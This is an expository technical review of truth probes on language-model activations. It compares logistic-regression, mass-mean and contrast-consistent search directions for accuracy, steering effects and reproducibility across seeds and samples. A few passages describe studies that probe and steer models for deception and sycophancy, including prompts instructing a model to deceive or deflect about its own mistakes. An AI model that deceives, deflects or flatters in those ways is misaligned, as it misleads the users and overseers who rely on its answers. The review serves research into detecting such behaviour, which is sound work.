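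Ying and colleagues compared logistic regression, difference of means and linear discriminant analysis on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained each on the last token, on the average over all tokens, and on every token as a separate example. Logistic regression on averaged tokens had the highest AUROC on kinds of truth that the probe hadn't been trained on. It had a small advantage, because they had already used it to choose the five layers for the comparison.

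Tilting the direction can lower a probe's accuracy on new data. A comparison on Llama-2-13b-chat covered eight ways of fitting a probe, 18 datasets and ten layers. Linear discriminant analysis, which is the mass-mean probe with the covariance correction, beat the plain difference of means on data like its training data but did worse on other datasets. The probe that generalised best was a plain difference of means from layer 21. On average, it kept 92.8% of the accuracy of probes trained directly on each dataset.

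The covariance correction removes interference from the features that varied in the training statements. Different features may vary in other statements, and these may interfere more with the tilted direction than with the mass-mean direction. If the unrelated feature in the two-dimensional example moved activations along a line at −60 degrees instead of 30, the tilted probe's accuracy would fall to 86%, while the mass-mean probe's would rise to 99.99%. But tilting can help on new data if the same unrelated feature varies more there. This may be why logistic regression generalised best in one comparison and difference of means in the other.

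### Pushing activations along each direction

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect a model's output. They showed Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B two translation statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third followed by "This statement is:". They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true. Most of the probes were trained on statements about cities or numbers, so the experiment tested their directions on a new topic.

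Let $D$ be the model's probability of "TRUE" minus its probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. For false statements, the normalised indirect effect is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

An NIE of 0 means the push had no effect. An NIE of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones. The formula for true statements is the same with true and false swapped. Each cell in the table gives logistic regression first and mass-mean second.

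| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.77 | 0.19, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.58 | 0.99, 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33, 0.85 | 0.52, 0.97 | 0.61, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.95 |
| "Larger" | 0.28, 0.71 | 0.27, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.67 | 0.96, 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.07, 0.26 | 0.13, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.66 | 1.02, 1.03 |
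| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.70 | 0.08, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.68 | 0.46, 0.27 |

In the four rows about truth, the mass-mean direction had a larger effect than the logistic regression direction in 14 of 16 comparisons. The advantage was mostly in the smaller model. On Llama-2-13B, the average effect was 0.24 for logistic regression and 0.72 for mass-mean. On Llama-2-70B, the averages were 0.79 and 0.83.

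Accuracy did not predict these effects. In Llama-2-13B, the logistic-regression probe trained on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of translations correctly, but pushing along its direction had effects of only 0.07 and 0.13. Adding "smaller" statements to the training data made probes more accurate on translations but weakened their effect in Llama-2-13B, which Marks and Tegmark call surprising.

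Part of the gap comes from how they set the size of the push. They scaled each direction so that adding it would give the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. If $\alpha$ is the angle between a probe's direction and the difference of means $\theta$, the push has length $\lVert\theta\rVert\cos\alpha$. Along $\theta$, it covers only a fraction $\cos^2\alpha$ of the distance between the means, while a mass-mean push covers all of it. If the model's output responded in proportion to the distance covered, an angle of 55 degrees would be enough to reduce the effect to a third, about the ratio seen on Llama-2-13B.

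A mass-mean push also has an advantage whichever direction the model uses. Adding $\theta$ moves the average false activation in the training set exactly onto the average true one. Along any direction that later layers read linearly, it therefore adds the full average difference between the two groups, whether that difference reflects truth or something else that separates them. A large effect is evidence that $\theta$ contains something the model uses, but not that it contains only truth.

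The probes in the last row of the table illustrate the problem. They learned to separate likely from unlikely continuations of text that makes no factual claims, and they classified statements poorly overall. Still, shifting Llama-2-13B's activations along their mass-mean direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and probability are strongly correlated in translation statements (0.95 for Llama-2-70B), which may explain why a likelihood direction can work like a truth direction on those statements.

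### Premises and conclusions

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether moving one statement along a truth direction also moves a related statement. They used school science questions with supporting facts. For example, the model reads that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there, followed by a proposed answer to the question of when New York's days are shortest. The text describes each fact and the answer as "correct" or "incorrect".

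On Llama-2-13B, the study pushed the activations of the premises towards "false" along a truth direction in layers 8 to 14, then used the same direction to score the answer that followed. As expected, this made answers that the premises supported less probable and answers that they contradicted more probable. Logistic-regression directions had a smaller effect than mass-mean directions and those from contrast-consistent reflection, an unsupervised variant of CCS that the study introduced. The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points.

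Every push in this experiment had the same length, equal to the distance between the two group means, which avoids one problem with the earlier experiment. A tilted direction still covers only $\cos\alpha$ of that distance, but tilting reduces the effect less than it did before. The probes' scores also responded to premises. When Schouten and colleagues trained probes on text with premises and then added affirmed premises, the average score for supported answers rose from 0.50 to 0.90 with logistic regression and from 0.50 to 0.86 with mass-mean. The logistic-regression probes were also more accurate, at 98% against 93% in their best layers. So the logistic-regression direction was better at detecting the effects of a premise than at producing them.

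### Newer steering results

Which method detects better and which steers better can depend on the behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared logistic regression and mass-mean directions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy. It scaled each direction as Marks and Tegmark had, but tried several strengths between −2 and 2. Logistic regression detected better and mass-mean steered better for deception and high stakes. The results were reversed for sycophancy, with mass-mean detecting better and logistic regression steering better.

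These behaviours differ from the truth of a statement, although the experiments use factual statements. For deception, the training texts repeat 306 true facts, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to deceive. The last five words of each fact are removed, so the probe reads the same text in both groups. For sycophancy, the texts are replies to a professor's claim. Every sycophantic reply agrees with the professor, compared with 29% of the candid ones.

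Bajwa and Poesio attribute the reversal partly to the data. The imbalance in agreement could contribute, because it gives the difference of means a large component for agreement in general, which is not the same as sycophancy. Logistic regression can reduce this component because the data also contain honest agreement. That might explain why logistic regression steers better, but not why mass-mean detects better.

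Adarsh and colleagues tested steering only with mass-mean directions, so their results don't show whether logistic regression would do worse. They asked the model to support or refute a statement and counted how often steering reversed whether its answer was true. At the best combination of layer and strength, steering reversed every test answer in seven of eight datasets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the rate ranged from 45% to 100%, or from 11% to 100% if the prompt included background text. So steering with a mass-mean direction doesn't work reliably in every model.

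Within a single method, too, a direction that classifies many kinds of truth does not necessarily make answers more truthful. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ying and colleagues compared a direction fitted to many kinds of truth with directions specific to one kind. They measured how much steering along each direction widened the gap in log probability between the right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. The changes were small. The specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07.

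### Reported angles

Comparisons of truth probes usually report accuracies and steering effects, and very few give the cosine between the logistic-regression and mass-mean directions. The closest direct comparison is for honesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 scenarios in which an assistant has made a mistake and the affected user asks about it. In each scenario, one system prompt told the model to report truthfully and another told it to deflect. They averaged the activations over each response and fitted a logistic regression to these averages. They report that the regression's direction closely aligns with the difference of means at every layer, both for honesty and compassion, the other trait they studied.

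However, if both honesty directions come from the same 100 responses, they share the quirks of that sample, which makes them more similar. Dishonest responses may also differ from honest ones in tone or detail, and both methods can pick up these differences. So the result doesn't show what the angle would typically be for plain true and false statements.

Vectors with similar steering effects can also point in different directions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors intended to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer. Vectors found by optimisation had comparable effects on behaviour to difference-of-means vectors but were almost perpendicular to them, with absolute cosines of at most 0.04. Two ways of constructing a difference of means gave vectors with a cosine of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, the largest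 model, but only 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. These vectors target faithfulness rather than truth, but the experiment shows that "difference of means" doesn't specify a direction unless we know which texts are averaged.

### How well each direction reproduces

In September 2026, Said and colleagues measured the split-half agreement of both methods for sentiment rather than truth. Their texts were pairs of messages about the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed. They averaged the agreement over 20 ways of dividing 15 topics into two groups. Before comparing logistic-regression weights, they converted the weights back to the original units of the activations.

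The table gives their results for English. The final-token columns use the activation at the last token of each message, and the averaged columns use the mean activation over all its tokens.

| Model | Mean difference, final token | Logistic regression, final token | Mean difference, averaged | Logistic regression, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
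| Gemma 4 12B | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| AfroLlama V1 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Across English, Hausa and Yoruba, the mean-difference direction reproduced better than the logistic regression direction in all 23 comparisons, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 17. The design somewhat favours the mean-difference method, because Said and colleagues chose the layers where its directions agreed best on other topics. They also used only one penalty for logistic regression.

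High accuracy didn't guarantee a reproducible direction. In Gemma 4 12B, a probe at the layer used for the final-token comparison classified 99.2% of English test messages correctly, but logistic-regression directions from two halves of the topics had a cosine of only 0.40, an angle of 66 degrees. Mean-difference directions weren't always stable either. In the main final-token experiment, which used 100 divisions, their agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa, and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Where agreement was lowest, at 0.10 in Gemma 4 E2B, a probe still reached 62.5% accuracy, above the 50% expected by chance.

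Part of the difference between the methods comes from how they treat dimensions along which activations barely vary. Along a dimension with variance $v$, the difference between two group means from $n$ texts in total has a sampling error of about $2\sqrt{v/n}$. The covariance correction, which logistic regression approximates when the penalty is weak, divides by $v$, so the error becomes $2/\sqrt{nv}$. With 60 texts, a dimension with variance 1 has an error of 0.26 both before and after the correction. For a dimension with variance 0.0001, the error grows from 0.0026 to 26. A penalty limits this growth, and the mass-mean method avoids it.

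Sampling noise also limits how similar the two methods' directions can appear. For averaged English activations in Gemma 4 E4B, the split-half agreements are 0.790 and 0.327. Using the Spearman–Brown formula, we estimate agreements of 0.88 and 0.49 for directions fitted to all 15 topics, which gives a noise ceiling of 0.66. So even if both methods had the same underlying direction, we would expect directions from independent samples of this size to lie about 49 degrees apart. For final-token activations, the ceiling is 0.87 and the angle is about 30 degrees.

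These figures may not apply to truth, where families often contain hundreds or thousands of similarly worded statements. But interpreting the cosine between a logistic-regression truth direction and a mass-mean one would also require each method's split-half agreement on the same model and statements.

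## Does contrast-consistent search find the supervised direction, and the same one on every run?

The direction that contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds can depend on its random starting vector as well as on the statements. On some datasets, nearly every run finds the same direction, which is fairly close to a supervised one. On others, the runs find different directions, or they find the same one but it has little to do with truth. The outcome depends largely on what differs, besides truth, between the two texts in each contrast pair.

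### Why the starting point matters

The CCS loss isn't convex. Suppose that $b = 0$ and that some vector $w$ separates the pairs so well that the loss is close to zero. The loss is then also close to zero at $-w$, which only swaps the two groups. Halfway between these two points, at $w = 0$, every probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25 per pair, whereas a convex loss would be close to zero everywhere between them.

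Two minima that differ only in sign are harmless, since they lie on the same line. A problem arises when the two texts in a pair differ in something besides truth. Suppose each "Yes" activation has a truth coordinate of ±1 and a second coordinate of ±2 for an unrelated feature, with all four combinations equally common, and each "No" activation is the exact opposite of its partner. Every direction is then perfectly consistent, so the loss depends only on the confidence term, which penalises scores near zero.

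The scores along $w = (w_1, w_2)$ are $\pm w_1 \pm 2w_2$. If $|w_1| = 2|w_2|$, half the pairs score zero and the loss can't fall below 0.125. These points form a ridge in the loss between the directions that sort pairs by truth and those that sort them by the other feature. Training that moves downhill in small steps never crosses the ridge, so the starting point determines which feature a run ends up using. If starting directions are spread evenly, about 30% of runs end up sorting by truth and 70% by the other feature.

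The usual remedy is to keep the restart with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues do. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) uses a similar method but selects the run by a confidence criterion. Selecting by loss makes the result more repeatable, but the chosen direction does not necessarily track truth any better. In the example, it almost always selects the unrelated feature, because that feature's larger coordinates allow a vector of the same length to produce more confident probabilities.

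Penalised logistic regression has a single solution, so training reaches it from any starting point if it runs to the end. Without a penalty, the direction is less clearly defined. For this reason, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a study of truth probes on Gemma 2 9B, leaves an unpenalised logistic-regression probe out of its main analysis.

Seeds can also affect supervised probes with more complicated designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained each of its probes with 100 seeds. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss instead of the median one reduced the test loss by only 0.008 on average, and the choice of probe design mattered much more. (These are the probe's own seeds. The seed used to train the language model is a separate matter.)

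### Cosines between CCS directions

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, measured how similar CCS directions are to each other and to supervised ones. They used three older language models (DeBERTa, GPT-Neo and UnifiedQA). They treated UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the text, and its decoder, which writes the answer, as separate models. The five datasets covered film reviews (IMDB), product reviews (Amazon), news topics (AG News), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE).

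For each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, they used 20 CCS probes to compute average cosines. Their supervised probe scores one activation at a time, as CCS does, so its direction has the same number of dimensions as a CCS direction and the two can be compared. The table shows averages over the five datasets.

| Model | CCS accuracy | Supervised accuracy | Cosine, CCS with CCS | Cosine, CCS with supervised |
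|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 69% | 88% | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 83% | 91% | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| DeBERTa | 77% | 91% | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| GPT-Neo | 55% | 76% | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Average | 71% | 87% | 0.78 | 0.36 |

The average cosines correspond to angles of 39 degrees between CCS directions and 69 degrees between CCS and supervised directions. Both are far from chance, since random directions had an average cosine of 0.02 with the CCS probes. But each training set had only 600 examples, and Fry and colleagues don't report how much the supervised direction would change with a different sample, so part of the 69 degrees could be sampling noise.

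As a baseline, random directions averaged 64% accuracy when their signs were chosen using labels, so CCS closed less than a third of the gap between random and supervised directions.

CCS runs sometimes agreed closely on a direction that didn't represent truth. On BoolQ, CCS directions in the UnifiedQA decoder had a cosine of 0.99 with each other and 0.86 with the supervised direction, and both methods were about 98% accurate. On RTE, CCS directions in the encoder had a cosine of 0.97 with each other but only 0.02 with the supervised direction, and their accuracy was 52%, compared with 70% for the supervised probe.

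Fry and colleagues also investigated what CCS looks for in practice. Along any direction of length one, let $\sigma_d^2$ be the mean squared difference between the two scores in a pair, and $\sigma_m^2$ the mean square of their sum. Their alternative method minimises

$$\lambda\,\sigma_m^2 - (1-\lambda)\,\sigma_d^2.$$

The $\lambda$ that made the resulting directions most similar to CCS directions was at least 0.9 in every setting, and their average cosine with CCS directions was 0.63. This suggests that CCS gives most weight to making the two scores in a pair cancel, and so avoids directions that reflect what the two texts have in common.

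Setting $\lambda = 0$ instead gives roughly the direction along which the pair differences vary most, which is the direction that principal component analysis (PCA) finds. PCA can be as accurate as CCS but find a nearly perpendicular direction. On film reviews in DeBERTa, CCS, PCA and the supervised probe all had accuracies of 95% or slightly more, but the CCS directions had a cosine of 0.68 with the supervised direction and only 0.06 with the PCA direction. CCS and logistic regression tilt away from interfering features, while PCA on pair differences and the mass-mean method do not.

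### Thirty seeds on Llama-2-7B

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested CCS on a more recent model, Llama-2-7B. They trained probes at layer 16 with 30 random seeds on each of nine datasets, using either the token that gives the answer (such as "positive") or the full stop after it. The table shows the mean accuracy and its standard deviation across seeds.

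| Dataset | Answer token | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 ± 0% | 91 ± 0% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0% | 100 ± 1% |
| City locations | 99 ± 0% | 99 ± 0% |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 93 ± 0% | 93 ± 0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 87 ± 0% | 87 ± 7% |
| Science questions (EntailmentBank) | 79 ± 10% | 82 ± 16% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 71 ± 14% | 85 ± 6% |
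| Plausible causes and effects (COPA) | 59 ± 6% | 48 ± 2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 54 ± 6% | 54 ± 7% |

CCS was very reliable on the three simple statement families and on product reviews. On SNLI, a single probe trained on the answer token could be a good classifier or a useless one. These results are accuracies, not angles between the probes' directions, so even where accuracy was stable, they don't establish that all 30 seeds found the same direction.

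To find out why results varied, Schouten and Bloem removed parts of the loss and retrained on the five datasets where CCS worked well. With only the confidence term, accuracy on the answer token stayed between 81% and 100%. With only the consistency term, it fell to between 60% and 70%. The confidence term is meant to rule out the useless solution in which every probability is 0.5. But when they ruled out that solution in other ways, such as by fixing the length of $w$, accuracy with the consistency term alone stayed low.

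Their explanation is that consistency alone is too easy to achieve. If activations hardly vary along a direction, both scores in every pair are close to zero, so their sum is also close to zero. The confidence term favours directions with larger scores, and activations usually vary a lot along these. On film reviews, probes trained with only that term had an average cosine of over 0.5 with the direction of greatest variation in the activations. The term therefore helps to find truth if truth is a prominent feature, but it also favours other prominent features.

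### Replacing the search with an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem propose asking how small the sum of the two scores is relative to the scores themselves. Write $a_i = w \cdot \tilde h_i^{Y}$ and $b_i = w \cdot \tilde h_i^{N}$ for the two scores of pair $i$. The simplest version subtracts the size of the scores from the size of their sum:

$$\sum_i (a_i + b_i)^2 - \sum_i (a_i^2 + b_i^2) = 2\sum_i a_i b_i.$$

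This is negative when the two scores in a pair tend to have opposite signs. The best direction makes it as negative as possible. Since each score is linear in $w$, the right-hand side equals $w^\top K w$, where

$$K = \sum_i \left(\tilde h_i^{Y}\tilde h_i^{N\top} + \tilde h_i^{N}\tilde h_i^{Y\top}\right).$$

The solution among vectors of length one is the eigenvector of $K$ with the most negative eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches or flips without turning, and its eigenvalue here equals the objective along that direction. The solution can be computed with standard linear algebra, without a random start. A second version divides the two sums instead of subtracting them, which gives 0 when the scores always cancel and 2 when they are always equal.

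Both versions matched CCS almost exactly on datasets where CCS gave the same accuracy for every seed. On the other datasets, they fell between its best and worst runs. For the answer token on SNLI, the two versions were 82% and 73% accurate, while the CCS runs in this comparison ranged from 49% to 90%.

Removing the random seed doesn't ensure that the method finds truth. In the two-feature example, each pair contributes an average of −2 to the objective along the truth coordinate and −8 along the unrelated one. The eigenproblem therefore always returns the unrelated feature first and truth second.

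### Pairs that differ in more than truth

The eigenvalues help explain why CCS is stable on some datasets and not on others. For product reviews, one eigenvalue is clearly larger in magnitude than the rest, so the pairs isolate a single feature. For SNLI, the eigenvalues are much closer together, a pattern Schouten and Bloem find consistently on the datasets where CCS is unreliable.

One problem appears in COPA, where each question describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. The two halves of a contrast pair each select one of them. For instance, a host serves dinner, and the guests are either gracious or go hungry. The wrong answer is often more unpleasant as well as less plausible. Schouten and Bloem looked at the pairs that differed most along the first eigenvector and found that this eigenvector tracked sentiment, with bad events at one end and good ones at the other.

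The second eigenvector identified the correct answer 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best CCS run. Llama-2-7B therefore has a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones on COPA, but that direction isn't the most prominent difference between the texts. Schouten and Bloem needed labels to discover that the second eigenvector was the relevant one.

Close eigenvalues also make the eigenvector sensitive to the sample of statements. Suppose two directions have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.2, and sampling error adds 0.05 to the off-diagonal entries of the matrix. The first eigenvector then turns by 3.6 degrees, but if the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.9, the same error turns it by 22.5 degrees. So a method with no random seed can still fail the test of practical identifiability, because another sample of similar statements might give a noticeably different direction.

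### Any yes/no feature can satisfy the loss

The proof by Farquhar and colleagues that any yes/no feature can reach the optimal CCS loss is short. Take any feature $h$ that is either 0 or 1 for each question, such as whether the question begins with "What". Define a probe by

$$p_i^{Y} = h(q_i), \qquad p_i^{N} = 1 - h(q_i).$$

The two probabilities always sum to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence term is zero too. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to each question is the value of $h$.

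Their second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1, using the symmetric version of the loss. Replacing both probabilities $p$ with $1 - p$ on any set of questions leaves this loss unchanged. For example, when a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 becomes 0.1 and 0.7, the consistency penalty stays at 0.04 and the symmetric confidence penalty stays at 0.01. Choosing which questions to flip can therefore turn a probe for truth into a probe for any other yes/no feature with the same loss.

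The theorems prove that such probes exist, but they don't show that a linear probe can express them or that CCS will learn them. Which probe CCS learns depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, none of which is inherently biased toward truth. The paper also notes that Fabien Roger had already constructed several different probes with low CCS loss and high accuracy.

### Distracting features

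Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether CCS learns other features in practice, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They trained CCS with 50 seeds and reported every run, not just the one with the lowest loss.

One experiment added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many seeds identified the added word 100% of the time and others did not, even though the seeds differed only in their starting vectors. PCA and a standard clustering method also learned the added word.

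A direction that simply detects "Banana" violates CCS's consistency condition, because both texts in a pair end in the same word and so get the same score. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests how CCS can still learn this feature. Language models may have separate directions for combinations of features, such as whether a text has either "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Exactly one text in every pair fits this description, so a probe can use it to satisfy the loss. CCS's normalisation removes the average difference between "positive" and "negative" texts, but not this combination, which averages out over the dataset.

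In one experiment with a less artificial distraction, Farquhar and colleagues added a sentence to each review giving the opinion of a character called Alice. The CCS probe predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, with little variation between seeds. They point out that the probe may be detecting whether the word she uses matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than representing her opinion as such.

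In a subtler version, the prompt contained examples in which Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the seeds predicted Alice's answer and the rest mostly predicted the correct one. PCA and clustering usually gave the correct answer. The run with the lowest loss might belong to either group of seeds.

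The distractions had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes followed it. An ordinary choice of prompt could also affect the probes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, probes on Chinchilla became more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to read each question literally and avoid myths.

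### Contrast pairs or the consistency loss?

Since CCS can learn features other than truth, its success on ordinary datasets may come more from the contrast pairs than from its loss. Farquhar and colleagues credit this argument to Scott Emmons, who observed in 2023 that simpler methods applied to the same pairs were 97–98% as effective as CCS. In the main comparison by Burns and colleagues, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the first principal component of the pair differences and 83.7% for logistic regression.

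The mathematics supports part of this argument. After normalisation, each group of activations has mean zero, so the variance of the difference between the two scores in a pair is

$$\operatorname{Var}(a - b) = \underbrace{E[a^2] + E[b^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{-\,2E[ab]}_{\text{consistency}}.$$

PCA finds the direction that maximises this variance, so it already favours large scores, as the confidence term in CCS does, and opposite scores, as the consistency term does. Schouten and Bloem show that their difference-based eigenproblem keeps only the preference for opposite scores.

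The first part of the formula can also make PCA pick the wrong direction. On the full-stop token in Llama-2-7B, the first principal component was only 51% accurate for city locations, 53% for product reviews and 56% for number comparisons, while the direction found by solving the eigenproblem was at least 93% accurate on all three. Later principal components did capture truth. The second was 97% accurate for cities and 92% for product reviews, and the fourth was 94% accurate for number comparisons. So consistency helps when a feature other than truth has a large variance, even though it adds little to the average accuracy that Burns and colleagues report.

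Similar accuracy also doesn't mean the methods find the same direction. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA give the same answer more often than their accuracies alone would predict, but in Fry and colleagues' experiments the average cosine between the CCS and PCA directions was only 0.17. These studies mostly used different models and settings, but their results are compatible because directions can be far apart and still sort most statements the same way, as the earlier example with two accurate probes showed.

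### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues propose a way to reduce the effect of distracting features without using truth labels. Their method, cluster normalisation, changes only the preparation of the activations:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. One text is true and the other is false, so the average should contain no information about which is which.
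2. Group these averages with a clustering algorithm. Pairs that contain "Banana" should end up in a different cluster from pairs that contain "Shed".
3. Normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster, then train CCS or PCA as usual.

Within the "Banana" cluster, the combination of word and label has the same value in every "positive" text, so subtracting the mean of those texts removes it. Truth remains because it varies within the cluster.

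The table shows average accuracies over 50 fits on Mistral-7B, for film reviews with a distraction in the prompt.

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clustering | PCA | PCA with clustering | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Clustering helped CCS considerably in both experiments, though its probes were still less accurate than the supervised ones. It made almost no difference to prompt sensitivity, where there was no added feature to remove. On a set of common claims, CCS was 66% accurate with the default prompt and 76% with one that introduced a careful professor. With clustering, the figures were 65% and 76%.

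Laurito and colleagues also failed to reproduce the earlier result with the anti-capitalist Alice. None of their CCS probes on Mistral-7B learned her opinion, even without clustering. They suspect that the feature is less prominent in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 70 billion. If so, the choice of language model can determine whether CCS finds truth on a given dataset, even with identical prompts.

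Clustering also works only if the distraction forms recognisable groups in the averaged activations. It can't remove a feature that, like truth, differs between the two texts of each pair, such as the sentiment of the answers in COPA.

### When CCS and supervised probes coincide

In Fry and colleagues' experiments, CCS directions were close to supervised ones mainly where CCS was about as accurate as the supervised probe. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of the probe's in seven of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The average cosine similarity between the two methods' directions was 0.70 in those seven and 0.18 in the other 13, where CCS was at least five points less accurate.

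Even among the seven, the cosine ranged from 0.39 to 0.86, and the average of 0.70 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Six of the seven used film or product reviews, where a statement is true if it correctly describes a review as positive or negative, so the evidence for a shared direction comes mainly from judgements of sentiment. CCS and a supervised probe might agree more closely on simple factual statements, such as those about cities, since CCS is extremely accurate on them in Llama-2-7B, but Schouten and Bloem don't report the angle between their directions.

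Burns and colleagues used datasets balanced between true and false answers, and Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, report that CCS does worse without that balance. One possible reason is that CCS normalises the "Yes" activations by subtracting their mean. Suppose truth shifts an activation by +1 and falsehood shifts it by −1. If "Yes" is correct for half the questions, the mean shift is 0 and truth contributes a variance of 1. If "Yes" is correct for 90% of them, the mean shift is 0.8. After subtraction, the true texts are at 0.2 and the false ones at −1.8, and the variance is only 0.36. Truth is then less prominent relative to other features. A supervised probe doesn't need truth to be prominent, because it is trained on the labels.

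CCS has also performed poorly on harder tasks. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), even with the best layer and the better of the two signs, it was 67% accurate on school mathematics problems, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on judgements of which reply is more helpful. Another unsupervised method reached 77%, 91% and 68% on the same tasks, so the lack of labels doesn't by itself explain CCS's low accuracy. There is little reason to expect a CCS direction with 53% accuracy to match a good supervised one.

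*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) fits CCS, PCA and supervised probes to activations from the same layer, and scores each contrast pair by the difference between its two activations along the probe's direction. All three directions lie in the same space, so it would be easy to measure how closely they match on newer models by computing their cosines.

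Even without labels, an experimenter can gauge whether the contrast pairs isolate a single feature by checking whether different seeds agree and whether one eigenvalue stands out. To find out whether that feature is truth, the experimenter needs at least a few statements already known to be true or false, preferably ones for which truth and the likely distracting features would give different answers.

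## Why can many different directions separate true from false?

A language model can have dozens of perpendicular directions that each separate true statements from false ones, but removing one well-chosen direction can make every linear probe fail. Fabien Roger found both in the same activations in 2023. Both can be true because perpendicular directions can each capture part of a single difference between true and false statements.

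### Roger's experiments

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Roger tested CCS on two older models: an 11-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, and GPT-J, which learned only to predict text. Roger ran each experiment with ten random seeds, using datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate.

Roger tested untrained CCS probes by drawing random directions of length one and choosing their signs with labels, as is usual for CCS. On some easy datasets, these probes averaged about 75% accuracy. So a trained CCS probe with 80% accuracy on such a dataset has learned much less than a comparison with 50% suggests. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random directions would do this well on most models and datasets.

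A rough calculation shows what the 75% implies. CCS in effect classifies a pair by the difference between its two activations, so anything the two texts share cancels out. Suppose truth shifts these differences by $\pm m$ along one line, and everything else adds a total variance $T$, spread over many dimensions. The average accuracy of a random direction, once its sign is right, is then

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt T}\right).$$

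This equals 75% when $m^2 = T$, meaning truth accounts for half of the variance in the differences. Random directions do well when truth is the main difference between the two texts.

Roger then looked for perpendicular probes, using an idea from Nora Belrose. Recursive CCS trains a series of probes, each with a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Average accuracy decreased only slightly over 20 rounds. Weighted sums of these directions often worked as well.

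Without the constraint, ten runs on the same dataset found roughly the same direction, though by a fairly loose standard, since Roger counts a cosine of 0.4 (an angle of 66 degrees) as large in these spaces. Other directions also worked, despite this agreement between seeds. CCS training is more likely to find some directions than others, and it found the alternatives only when the constraint ruled out the direction it would otherwise have found.

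Finally, Roger removed the difference between the mean activations of true and false texts. Both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy, whereas removing the first CCS direction had lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

### The dispute over redundancy

Roger concluded that CCS finds only one of many "truth-like" features, and that identifying the one that matches a model's beliefs might be hard. Burns accepted the results but not this conclusion. If 20 directions sort statements into the same two groups, Burns considers them roughly equivalent for reading off answers. Two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space should have many boundaries between them, each with its own direction. Burns also took the last experiment as a sign that there is really only one truth-like feature, and suggested finding it without labels by sorting the statements with CCS and then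 taking the difference between the means of the two groups.

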